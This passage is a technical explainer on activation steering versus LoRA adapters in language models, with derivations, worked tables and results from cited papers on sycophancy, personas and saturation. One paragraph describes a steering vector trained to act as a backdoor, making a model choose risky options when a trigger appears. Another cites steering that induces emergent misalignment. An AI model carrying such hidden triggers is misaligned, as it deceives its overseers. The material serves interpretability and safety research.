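| (4, 4) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (2, 6) | (3, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 4) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 4) | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The LoRA has the same effect as the vector on the first input, one sixth of that effect on the second, none on the third and the opposite effect on the fourth. Changing m rescales the whole column without changing these proportions. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, calls a rank-1 LoRA a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. A higher-rank LoRA can also add different directions on different inputs.

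An edit that is the same for every input can still produce behaviour that depends on the input. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a single vector on a backdoor task, in which a model should choose risky options when a trigger is in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. They added the vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was there. The model got nearly all new examples of the same kind right. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that when the trigger is in the prompt, attention fetches information from it that pushes the model towards risk. In line with this, the backdoor stopped working when they restored the original attention queries in all the layers. Both the vector and a LoRA did poorly on a harder test, in which the model had to report that it had a backdoor.

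### When a shift can replace a weight edit

A change to the weights always produces some change in the activations, so one could imitate any adapter perfectly by adding exactly that change. Adila and colleagues asked when a simple edit to the activations can do this. They looked at the feed-forward part of a layer, which in most current models computes

u = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h), output = W_d u

Here φ is a smooth non-linear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W_g, W_u and W_d are weight matrices. If fine-tuning changes these by small amounts D_g, D_u and D_d, the output changes by approximately

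D_d u + W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (D_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (D_u h)]

If one instead leaves the weights alone and adds a small shift s to h before the feed-forward part, the output changes by approximately

W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g s) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u s)]

The two expressions have the same structure, except that the second has no term matching D_d u, the effect of changing the last matrix. A shift added before the feed-forward part has to pass through the old W_d, but one added after the feed-forward part can include the missing term directly.

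The result holds only for small changes, because the calculation drops second-order terms. Doubling m doubles the edit but quadruples the leading error, so the match gets worse relative to the size of the edit. The shift must also be able to vary with the input, because both u and h do. Adila and colleagues mostly use "steering" to mean a small trained adapter on the activations, which can vary in this way. A fixed vector can match a weight edit only to the extent that the edit has the same effect on every input. The shift must also account for the whole layer, which includes attention as well as the feed-forward block. In one Llama model, the feed-forward output had only 40 to 70% of the length of the layer's total output. Adila and colleagues therefore make the shift at the end of the layer, in the residual stream.

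Even there, the two kinds of edit can do different things. Let x be the stream going into the feed-forward part and F(x) the features that its last matrix combines. Changing that matrix gives entry i of the new stream the form

x_i + Σ_j α_j F_j(x)

while a linear edit of the finished stream gives it the form

Σ_j β_j (x_j + F_j(x))

(The second line assumes that the original last matrix is the identity.) The weight edit can change how much each feature contributes, but x_i passes through unchanged, so the edit can't halve what earlier layers added to the stream unless F happens to contain a copy of x. The activation edit can halve it, but it also halves the feed-forward contribution, because the two have already been added together. A fixed vector adds a constant and leaves both parts as they are.

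Using both kinds of edit at once removes these restrictions in theory, but the measured gain was small. Adila and colleagues trained the two together, with a constraint that kept them from learning the same thing. Across three models and three datasets, the combination beat every alternative in three of nine comparisons, by at most 0.6 points.

Their experiments also give an idea of how much input dependence is worth. They trained different edits on six tasks, mostly reasoning and mathematics, and compared the accuracy with full fine-tuning. The figures are average differences in percentage points:

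| Model | One fixed vector per layer | Rank-1 activation adapter per layer | LoRA of rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.1 |

On average, the fixed vectors come surprisingly close, given that they add the same thing to every token. The one large gap is on ListOps, a task with long nested lists of operations, where the right treatment of a number depends on its position in the nesting. Qwen3-4B reached 65.3% on it with fixed vectors, 74.0% with a rank-8 activation adapter and 78.0% with LoRA. A trait like sycophancy is probably closer to the tasks where fixed vectors do well, since flattery doesn't require a different calculation for each token. But these vectors are trained and added at every layer, which is a more powerful edit than adding a single difference-of-means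 vector at one layer.

### Why a LoRA on several layers is not linear in m

An adapter on two successive layers produces the term m² D₂D₁x, but steering vectors produce no such term. In a linear model with vectors v₁ and v₂ added after the two layers,

W₂(W₁x + m v₁) + m v₂ = W₂W₁x + m (W₂v₁ + v₂)

If a model's layers were linear, its response to added vectors would be linear in m no matter how many layers received one, because the size of each vector does not depend on the residual stream it is added to. Adapters would make the response nonlinear even then. Real layers are nonlinear, so in practice the response to both kinds of edit is nonlinear.

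A single layer is enough for this if the adapter edits matrices that work together. In attention, the score between two tokens x and y is the product of a query and a key, and editing both matrices gives

(W_Q x + m D_Q x) · (W_K y + m D_K y)

which contains m² (D_Q x) · (D_K y). The adapters of Lowet and Kurzeja edit only the output matrix of attention, so they avoid this particular product, though they still have the cross terms between layers.

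As an illustration, suppose that the stream is a single number and an adapter makes each of two layers multiply it by 1 + 0.5m. The output is then (1 + 0.5m)² times the input. The table compares this with one edited layer and with six, with the numbers chosen so that all three have the same strength at m = 1:

| m | One layer, 1 + 1.25m | Two layers, (1 + 0.5m)² | Six layers, (1 + 0.145m)⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
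| −3 | −2.75 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| −2 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| −1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 6.25 | 8.70 |

With two layers, going from m = 0 to m = 1 adds 1.25 to the output, but going from m = 0 to m = −1 removes only 0.75. At m = −2 the output is 0. Below −2, the output rises again, and m = −3 gives the same result as m = −1. For positive m, the output grows faster than linearly, and more so with six layers than with two.

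The coefficient sweep by Ekin and colleagues, in which perplexity at m = 3 was 219 with six adapters but only 5.51 with one, looks like a dramatic case of this. Part of the drama comes from the scale. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it exaggerates large losses. Taking logarithms gives the loss that each setup adds compared with its own value at m = 1:

| m | Added loss, six layers | Added loss, one layer | Ratio |
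|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.33 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4.85 | 1.03 | 4.7 |

The six-layer setup is between four and five times as sensitive at every coefficient. This ratio doesn't rise with m, as we would expect it to if high powers of m caused the difference. A simpler possible explanation is that six adapters make a larger edit in total. They have about 2.4 million parameters, against 0.4 million for one adapter. Each adapter also reads a normalised copy of the stream, so its output can't keep growing in proportion to the stream as it does in the illustration. Cross-layer terms surely exist in this model, but the sweep is weak evidence that they cause the collapse. A better test would compare one adapter with six that together shift the final layer by the same amount at m = 1.

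### Extracting a vector from an adapter

Since an adapter changes the activations, one can measure the change and use it as a steering vector. The procedure is to run the same text through the model with and without the adapter, subtract the activations at each token, and average:

v = average over texts and tokens of (h with adapter − h without adapter)

For sycophancy, one would run the conversation about the Nile through the original model and through the model with the sycophancy adapter. The text is the same both times, so differences in content can't affect the vector, as they can in a difference of means. But the vector will contain everything the adapter learned, including the length and format of its training examples.

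*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses this construction for models fine-tuned on a narrow task, averaging within each prompt and then across prompts. It studies emergent misalignment, in which such narrow training leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. The extracted vectors can cause the same behaviour without any change to the weights.

Whether a single vector can replace an adapter depends on how much the adapter's output varies. To measure this in Gemma-3-12B, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained adapters at a single layer on tasks such as always choosing the risky option. They recorded what the adapter added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Almost all pairs of these additions lay along the same line, although the adapters had a rank of 64 and could have used many directions. The researchers then extracted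 a fixed vector, either by taking the main direction of variation or by averaging the additions after scaling them to equal length. They set the vector's size to match the adapter's average output along that direction. On a task that required inferring the function 3x + 2 from examples, these vectors worked at early layers, but less reliably than the adapter.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the comparison ignored signs, so an adapter that pushes forwards on some tokens and backwards on others would also have passed, even though a fixed vector can't do that. Second, each task involves one hidden concept, such as riskiness, and an adapter that teaches one concept is more likely to act along a single direction than one that teaches several.

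Wang, Yao and Chen tested how much it helps to compare a model with and without an adapter. They trained adapters for text style and extracted a vector from the feed-forward outputs, using an average that limits the influence of unusual examples. When they steered Qwen2.5-7B towards difficult explanations, a judging model rated the difficulty at 8.42 out of 10. The rating fell only to 7.90 without the adapter comparison, but to 4.26 when they used only the last token instead of averaging over all tokens of the response.

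One can also calculate the vector from the slope of the activations at m = 0, without ever running the adapter at full strength. For one text, the activation as a function of m is

h(m) = h(0) + m h′(0) + remainder

where the size of the remainder is at most ½ m² times the largest second derivative between 0 and m. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, average h′(0) over many prompts and use the result as the steering vector. This introduces two errors, one from ignoring the remainder and one from replacing each prompt's slope by the average. The authors show that a bound on the curvature limits both.

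The slope and the full difference are different vectors when the response is curved. In the two-layer illustration, the slope at m = 0 is 1, while the difference between m = 1 and m = 0 is 1.25. At m = −1, the true change is −0.75, but the slope predicts −1 and the difference predicts −1.25. At m = 3, the true change is 5.25, but the slope predicts 3 and the difference predicts 3.75. The slope works better close to 0 and for small negative coefficients, while the difference works better near the trained strength and above it.

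Kunda and colleagues tested their slope vectors on three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), alone and in combination. Averaged over three models, the vectors produced the requested style in 42.6% of cases, compared with 27.4% for difference-of-means vectors and 78.2% for the adapters themselves, added together. Much of the gap between the slope vectors and the adapters may come from the number of layers, because the vectors acted at one layer and the adapters at all of them. The slope vectors' advantage over other vectors varied by model. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B they scored 55.4% and the best competing method 25.4%, but in Gemma-4-E2B the scores were 31.8% and 31.3%. Elaborate analogies had the largest drop from adapters to vectors, from 74.2% to 20.2%, while bullet points fell only from 94.3% to 63.5%. An analogy has to fit the question, so adding the same vector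 whatever the question is probably not enough.

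## Small coefficients shift the odds almost linearly

Over a limited range of small values, each equal step in the coefficient m often changes the log-odds of a behaviour by about the same amount. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derived this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* from an assumption about how models represent concepts. They then tested it together with putting examples in the prompt.

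### The derivation

Take a concept that is either present or absent, such as sycophancy in the assistant's reply. Suppose a logistic classifier can read the concept from the residual stream h. Such a classifier consists of a weight vector w and a constant w₀, and it calculates

log-odds = w·h + w₀, P = σ(log-odds)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. Steering replaces h with h + m v, which gives

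w·(h + m v) + w₀ = (w·h + w₀) + m (w·v)

The bracket on the right is the original log-odds. The number w·v does not depend on the input, so we can call it a and write

new log-odds = original log-odds + a m

Each unit of m therefore adds a to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(a).

In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the sycophancy vector was (3, 0) and the new conversation's stream was (2, 6). Suppose the classifier has weights (0.5, −0.75) and a constant of 1.5. The conversation starts with log-odds of 0.5 × 2 − 0.75 × 6 + 1.5 = −2, and a is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

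| m | Log-odds, −2 + 1.5m | Probability | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.5 | 0.03 | |
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | +0.09 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 | +0.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | +0.35 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.92 | +0.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | +0.06 |

Every step multiplies the odds by about 4.5, but the change in probability varies by a factor of six.

The value of a depends on the length of v and how well it aligns with w, so a, like m, has no natural unit. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a model chooses between two tasks while a vector steers the text of one task with coefficient m and the text of the other with −m. On average across six personas, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.05 at m = −0.06 to about 0.95 at m = 0.06. If the log-odds are linear in m over this range, a is about 49.

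### The effect of the starting point

Differentiating the sigmoid gives the change in probability for a very small step in m:

dP/dm = a P (1 − P)

The effect on probability is largest at P = 0.5, where it equals a/4. At P = 0.01 it is about 25 times smaller. A vector can therefore look useless on a behaviour that almost never or almost always occurs, even though it shifts the log-odds as much as it would at P = 0.5.

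This helps interpret the earlier sycophancy results, where steering changed Gemma's rate of giving way about three times as much as Llama's. At their unsteered rates, P(1 − P) is 0.19 for Gemma and 0.22 for Llama, so Llama's starting point was, if anything, slightly more favourable to a large change. The difference more likely comes from a smaller a in Llama, or from the range of coefficients the researchers could use on it.

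### What the derivation assumes

The result follows from two assumptions by elementary algebra. The concept must have a linear readout at the steered layer, and the model's behaviour must follow that readout. Bigelow and colleagues base the first assumption on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. If the directions are nearly orthogonal, a good classifier for one concept points along that concept's direction, and steering along it has little effect on the other concepts.

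A straight line at very small m would be weak evidence for any of this, because every smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. It's more informative to test how far the straight part extends and whether the same value of a still applies when the prompt changes.

### Steering as a prior, examples as evidence

Bayes' rule describes how a belief in a concept c should change after seeing a text x. In log-odds it is a sum:

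log [P(c | x) / P(not c | x)] = log [P(c) / P(not c)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | not c)]

The left side is the belief after reading the text. On the right, the prior log-odds are the belief beforehand, and the remaining term measures how much more likely the text is with c than without it. A steering vector adds a m regardless of the text, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the prior. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, so ten exchanges in which the assistant flatters the user make it more likely to do so again.

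If every example carried the same evidence, N examples would contribute an amount proportional to N. Earlier work had found that the benefit of further examples declines as a power law. Suppose the nth example contributes A / n^(1−q), with q between 0 and 1. Replacing the sum over N examples by an integral gives

∫₀ᴺ A n^(q−1) dn = (A/q) N^q = γ N^q

where γ is short for A/q. Adding the three contributions gives the combined formula:

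log-odds = a m + b + γ N^q

Here b is the log-odds without steering or examples, and the probability of the behaviour is σ(log-odds). (Some equations in the paper have an extra minus sign inside the sigmoid. Taken literally, they would make the behaviour rarer as evidence for it accumulates.)

In the formula, the vector contributes the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. A change in the prior would have this effect, but so would a fixed amount of extra evidence, so the formula alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

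### When behaviour switches

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when its log-odds pass 0. Setting the formula to 0 and solving for N gives the number of examples needed:

N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/q)

Keep a = 1.5 and b = −2 from the table, and suppose that γ = 0.5 and q = 0.5. Without steering, the condition is 0.5 √N = 2, so √N = 4 and the switch comes at 16 examples. In general √N* = 4 − 3m:

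| m | Log-odds without examples | Examples needed, N* |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −5 | 100 |
| −1 | −3.5 | 49 |
| 0 | −2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | −1.25 | 6.25, so 7 in practice |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Above m = 4/3, the behaviour is more likely than not even with no examples. The table also shows that the number of examples a unit of m replaces varies. Raising m from 0 to 1 replaces 15 examples, while raising it from −1 to 0 replaces 33, because later examples provide less evidence than early ones.

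Under the formula, the probability changes smoothly with m and N. With these numbers and no steering, it rises fairly gradually, from 0.27 at 4 examples to 0.50 at 16 and 0.73 at 36. Bigelow and colleagues call the curve N*(m) a phase boundary and emphasise that a small change in m or N can change behaviour suddenly, but this happens only if a or γ is large.

### The persona questionnaires

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used questionnaires that a model can answer as itself or as a persona. Each has 1,000 statements, and for each statement the model answers Yes or No to the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" The five main personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer is Yes for half of the statements and No for the other half, so a vector that only made the model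 say Yes more often would not make its answers match the persona's more often overall.

The prompt contained up to 128 other questions with the persona's answers before the target question. The steering vector was the difference between mean activations at the last token, and the researchers added it at one layer. They varied m from −10 to 10, in steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1. For each combination of m and N, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted a, b, γ and q to 725 of these averages for each pair of model and persona.

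In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability followed a sigmoid in m between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. The effect was close to linear between −1 and 1 and tapered off outside that range. At much larger coefficients, the answers drift towards chance (see the next section). Positive coefficients also moved the learning curve towards fewer examples and negative ones towards more, as the formula predicts.

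The researchers then left out a few neighbouring values of m at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. These are the correlations between predicted and measured values:

| Test | Probability of the behaviour | Switching point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not reported |
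| Traits that models already tend to show | 0.87 | not reported |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | not reported |

The 70-billion-parameter model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The sentiment task, in which a model had to learn that the labels positive, neutral and negative had swapped meanings, took many more. The formula worked in both cases, with different parameters.

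A correlation of 0.98 is a good result for four parameters and 725 averages, but it is easier to achieve than it sounds. The omitted values of m mostly lay between values used in the fit, so the test was largely interpolation. Many of the averages were also close to 1, and any curve that switches in roughly the right place will correlate well with such data. The predictions of N* are better evidence because they test where the switch occurs.

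The results also provide little evidence on whether m and N still add up once there are many examples, and they support the additive formula best where the outcome is uncertain. With many examples, the probability is near its ceiling for every m, and 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same although their log-odds differ by 2.3.

### Adapters and open-ended text

Xu and colleagues extended the test beyond Yes and No to complete written answers. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they found a roughly linear region at small m for steering vectors, LoRA and ordinary weight edits. The replication is only partly independent, because they took their choice of layers to steer from Bigelow and colleagues and used psychopathy as one of their three datasets.

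For an adapter at a single layer, the same derivation gives a slope of w·BAh instead of w·v. The log-odds are again linear in m for each input, but the slope varies between inputs because the adapter's output depends on the input.

Xu and colleagues fit a longer formula, with up to nine parameters, that also describes the collapse at large coefficients. They report an R² above 0.95 in most settings. These fits show that the whole curve has a regular shape, but they are weaker evidence that its middle is straight.

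Further training can also change the slope. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found sigmoid-like response curves for a vector that makes models refuse requests. The vector had less effect on a model whose training had used it to amplify refusals.

### Does the shift stay constant when the context changes?

Rearranging the combined formula gives

log-odds = a [m + (b + γ N^q) / a]

Changing the context should therefore shift the response curve along the m axis but leave its shape the same. In the worked example, the probability reaches one half at m = 4/3 with no examples in the context and at m = 0 with 16.

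Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared response curves in ordinary chat with those of the same models working as agents that call tools. Shifting the curve sideways described the difference better than rescaling its height in all five comparisons, and in four of the five in a stricter analysis. The size and direction of the shift varied: in Llama-3.1-8B the midpoint rose from 4.8 to 5.9, while for one Qwen2.5-7B vector it fell from 33.0 to 20.6. A pure shift would move the curve by the same amount at every height, but in three of the five comparisons the shift at one quarter of the effect differed from the shift at three quarters. The additive formula therefore seems to be a good first approximation here, but not exact.

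A more direct test is to keep adding evidence after steering. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models a record of coin tosses and measured the probability of heads on the next toss. They made a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on records with 25% heads from the average on records with 75% heads. When they added it at every position in Llama-3.1-8B, it shifted the log-odds by the same amount no matter how many new tosses followed, as the formula predicts. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew with the number of new tosses. In Qwen3-8B, the vector barely affected the current prediction but shifted the log-odds by 1.0 to 2.3 once new tosses arrived. Neither Qwen result fits a formula that just adds m and N.

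Even the Llama result doesn't fit well with the idea that the vector acts as a prior. A prior belief about how often a coin lands heads should matter less as tosses accumulate, but a constant shift in the log-odds of heads stays the same size. In this task, the vector acts more like a fixed bias on the answer than like a belief about the coin.

The effect also depends on how long the vector stays in place. Li and colleagues added it only at the last few positions of the original record, which moved the prediction by about as much as a real difference between records. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of this effect survived sixteen new tosses, compared with 42% for a real record. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove it. In Qwen3-8B, at most 24% survived, compared with 43% for a real record. Qwen3.8-27B, most of whose layers carry information forward in a running state instead of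 attending to earlier tokens, retained the vector's effect at least as well as that of a real record. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues describes a vector that stays on while the model processes the text, and adding a vector only briefly at an early point can have a quite different effect.

### More than two concepts

The derivation treats a concept as present or absent and ignores all others. With several concepts, each has its own classifier w_j, and one vector shifts all of their log-odds:

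change in the log-odds of concept j = m (w_j·v)

Steering along v leaves a concept unchanged only if the concept's classifier is orthogonal to v. A follow-up paper, *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), had Llama-3.1-8B rate the emotions in short stories after each sentence. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. These side effects were partly predictable, correlating at 0.65 with the distance between emotions on a map built from the model's own ratings.

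The same experiments cast doubt on a literal reading of the classifier. If behaviour followed w·h, w would be the most efficient direction to steer in. The researchers trained linear classifiers that predicted the ratings well from the activations, but steering along their weights at a single layer did almost nothing, because later layers undid the change. They had to steer seven layers at once, whereas a difference of means worked at one layer. Evidently, a direction that predicts a concept well is not always effective for steering.

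Having many possible outputs causes a further departure from linearity. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(m M) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M is the token's average log-probability after texts with the trait minus its average after texts without it. As with a vector added after the last layer, the log-odds between two tokens are linear in m, but the log-odds of one token against all the others are not, because the relative probabilities of those other tokens change with m.

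### Averages, layers and failures

The four parameters describe averages over many questions, and an average curve can be flatter than the curves for individual questions. Suppose half the questions have log-odds of −4 and half have 4, so that the average probability is 0.5. Adding 1 to the log-odds of every question raises the average only to 0.52, whereas a single question that started at 0.5 would rise to 0.73. Fitting a to average probabilities can therefore understate the shift on each question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* avoids this problem by averaging the difference between the two answers' logits and fitting a line to it for m between −1.5 and 1.5. That slope is still an average, so it doesn't show whether some questions respond weakly or in the wrong direction.

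The formula also depends on finding the right layer. The persona vectors worked well at one layer in each model (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 20 in Gemma-2-9B) and had no clear effect at most others. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect on behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent these concepts non-linearly, or not distinctly enough for any vector to capture, or that their method may have produced poor vectors. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, each of which would make *a* in the formula close to zero.

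## Large coefficients saturate the effect and damage the text

The additive formula, in which raising the coefficient m always makes the behaviour more likely, describes real models only within the linear range. Beyond that range, the effect levels off or reverses and the text deteriorates. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived several of these effects mathematically, and Xu and colleagues fitted a curve to them.

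### How token probabilities rise and fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens and the sets don't overlap. Every context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. Training can set each context's vector freely, and a single matrix turns that vector into logits, so no further layers follow the steering edit. They also assume that the trained model matches the probabilities in the data exactly. These assumptions are unrealistic, since real text mixes concepts and no list of words corresponds to sycophancy, but they allow exact results.

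With a difference of means as the steering vector, the probability of token z becomes

p_m(z) = p(z) exp(m M(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(m M(z′))

where M(z) is again the gap in the token's average log-probability between texts with and without the trait. M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Differentiating gives

dp_m(z)/dm = p_m(z) × [M(z) − average of M]

The average weights each token's M by the token's current probability. Its derivative with respect to m is the variance of M, so the average rises as m increases and passes the M of one token after another. A token becomes more likely while its M is above the average, and less likely once the average has passed it.

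Suppose that the reply to the user who disputes the course of the Nile could begin with only four words, and that a sycophancy vector gives them M values of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The last column shows how much the model's average loss rises on text written by the unsteered model:

| m | "Absolutely" (M = 2) | "Yes" (M = 1) | "The" (M = 0) | "No" (M = −1) | Both agreeing words | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
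| 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 4.46 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 8.58 |

The probability of "The" peaks near m = 0.3 and that of "Yes" near m = 2. "Absolutely" keeps rising because it has the highest M, while "No" keeps falling because it has the lowest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally in their model and that tokens outside the target concept always peak before tokens inside it. So over some range of m, the target concept becomes more likely while several of its tokens are still in use. At m = 6, the model begins almost every reply with the same word.

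The concept as a whole follows a sigmoid. The slope of its log-odds is the average M of its own tokens minus the average M of the rest. Both averages change with m, so the curve is not an exact logistic function, but it is close to one. In the example, each of the first four units of m adds between 1.4 and 1.7 to the log-odds. A concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M eventually disappears from the output. (The paper's text describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered probability, but its formula gives a limit of zero.)

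For the damage to the model as a whole, they calculated the change in cross-entropy, the average loss per token:

added loss ≈ ½ m² × (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

Doubling a small m therefore doubles the gain in the trait but quadruples the damage, so very weak steering does little damage relative to its effect. In the example, m = 0.1 would raise the share of agreeing words by about 0.025 and the loss by 0.003.

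The formula has no term proportional to m because a perfectly trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero in every direction. Real models aren't at a minimum for every kind of text, and Xu and colleagues found cases where a slight edit improved their measure of text quality.

### Why the output stops depending on the prompt

The four-word example leaves out normalisation, which matters a great deal at large m. Each layer of a transformer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, and so does the final matrix. The usual version, RMSNorm, computes

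LN(h) = √d × (h / ‖h‖) ⊙ g

where d is the number of entries and g is a vector of learned scale factors. Dividing by the norm means that only the direction of h matters. If we add m v at some layer, the stream after the last layer is

h + m v + R(m)

where R(m) is the sum of everything the later layers add. Those layers read normalised inputs, so R(m) stays within a fixed bound however large m becomes. For positive m, dividing the whole sum by m leaves its direction unchanged and gives h/m + v + R(m)/m. The first and last terms shrink to zero, which leaves v. The logits therefore approach U LN(v), where U is the final matrix, and this expression doesn't contain the prompt. For large negative m they approach U LN(−v).

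In the two-dimensional example, the sycophancy vector was (3, 0) and the second entry of the stream varied with the question. Take two conversations with streams (2, 6) and (1, −4), ignore the later layers, and scale each result to length 1:

| m | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.32, 0.95) | (0.24, −0.97) |
| 1 | (0.64, 0.77) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| 10 | (0.98, 0.18) | (0.99, −0.13) |
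| 100 | (1.00, 0.02) | (1.00, −0.01) |

By m = 100, the vector has reduced the information about the question to 1 or 2% of the stream, so the final matrix receives almost the same input for both.

This also explains why answers to Bigelow and colleagues' persona questionnaires drift towards chance at large coefficients. A model whose output no longer depends on the prompt gives the same answer to every statement, and that answer matches the persona's on exactly half of them.

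The proof covers steering vectors. For a LoRA at a single layer, dividing by m in the same way would leave BAx instead of v, and BAx depends on the input. At rank 1, BAx always lies along the column b, so at very large m the output should depend on the prompt only through the sign of a·x. At higher ranks, the output could depend on more information from the prompt.

### The tests on eleven models

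Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, mathematics and sycophancy. For most experiments, they built the vector from 500 generated texts that showed the concept and 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt, and they added it at every position.

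They picked the tokens with the highest probability at m = 200 and traced their probabilities back to smaller coefficients. As m increased, most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout. For sycophancy, the tokens that dominated at large m included "brilliant", "superior", "absolutely" and "impeccable". Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U shape around m = 0 in every model and flattened at large m, as expected from the normalisation argument. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell as they steered towards evil.

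The sigmoid held less reliably for whole concepts, and the paper describes this shape as "more often true than false" across its additional plots. Steering early layers gave erratic curves, and the dominant tokens were often unrelated to the concept. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and the curves for lying were messier than those for joy. At some settings the most likely token was a full stop or a dash, and the text degenerated without showing the concept. The dominant tokens had the highest M at the final layer, but generally not in the middle layers.

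Each concept's probability was estimated by sampling 32 completions for each of twelve prompts and having another model judge whether the concept was present. For the concept "evil" in Gemma-3-1B, the estimated probability rose early, dipped and then rose again. The judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and giving it a stricter prompt removed most of the early rise.

Apart from this mistake, a reply counted as showing the concept under the original judging prompt if it contained any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A reply that repeated "brilliant" fifty times would have counted as sycophantic. The sigmoid therefore describes how often words linked to the concept appear, and is only weak evidence that the model behaves as intended at large m.

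### Separating preference from utility

A measure of the trait alone can't distinguish a model that flatters fluently from one that repeats compliments. Xu and colleagues therefore separate preference, the tendency towards a concept, from utility, the ability to produce coherent text that fits the task. For the two ready-written answers on which they base their log-odds, they assume that

P(answer with the concept) = P(utility) × P(preference for the concept)
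P(answer without it) = P(utility) × P(preference against it)

The two preference probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the first line by the second cancels the utility, and adding the lines cancels the preference. With L₊ and L₋ for the losses on the two answers (their negative log-probabilities), this gives

preference log-odds = L₋ − L₊

utility log-odds = log [ (e^(−L₊) + e^(−L₋)) / (1 − e^(−L₊) − e^(−L₋)) ]

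Suppose the losses are 1.5 for the sycophantic answer and 1.0 for the honest one. The preference is −0.5, so the model favors the honest answer. The probabilities are 0.22 and 0.37, which gives a utility of 0.37. If steering changes the losses to 1.2 and 2.0, the preference rises to 0.8 and the utility falls to −0.26. The model now favors the sycophantic answer, but the combined probability of the two answers has fallen.

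The utility measure is rather crude because it counts any third answer as a failure, even an excellent one. Long answers also have tiny probabilities. When lengths differ, Xu and colleagues allow the average loss per token instead, but then the two "probabilities" can add up to more than 1, which leaves the utility undefined. A fall in this measure means that the model has become less likely to produce one of the two given answers, not necessarily that its own text is bad.

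In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the preference curves for steering vectors, LoRAs and direct edits to one weight matrix typically have a linear range, a transitional region where they bend, and a plateau. Utility is highest near m = 0, falls as m moves away from zero in either direction, and then levels off.

### The validity-decay formula

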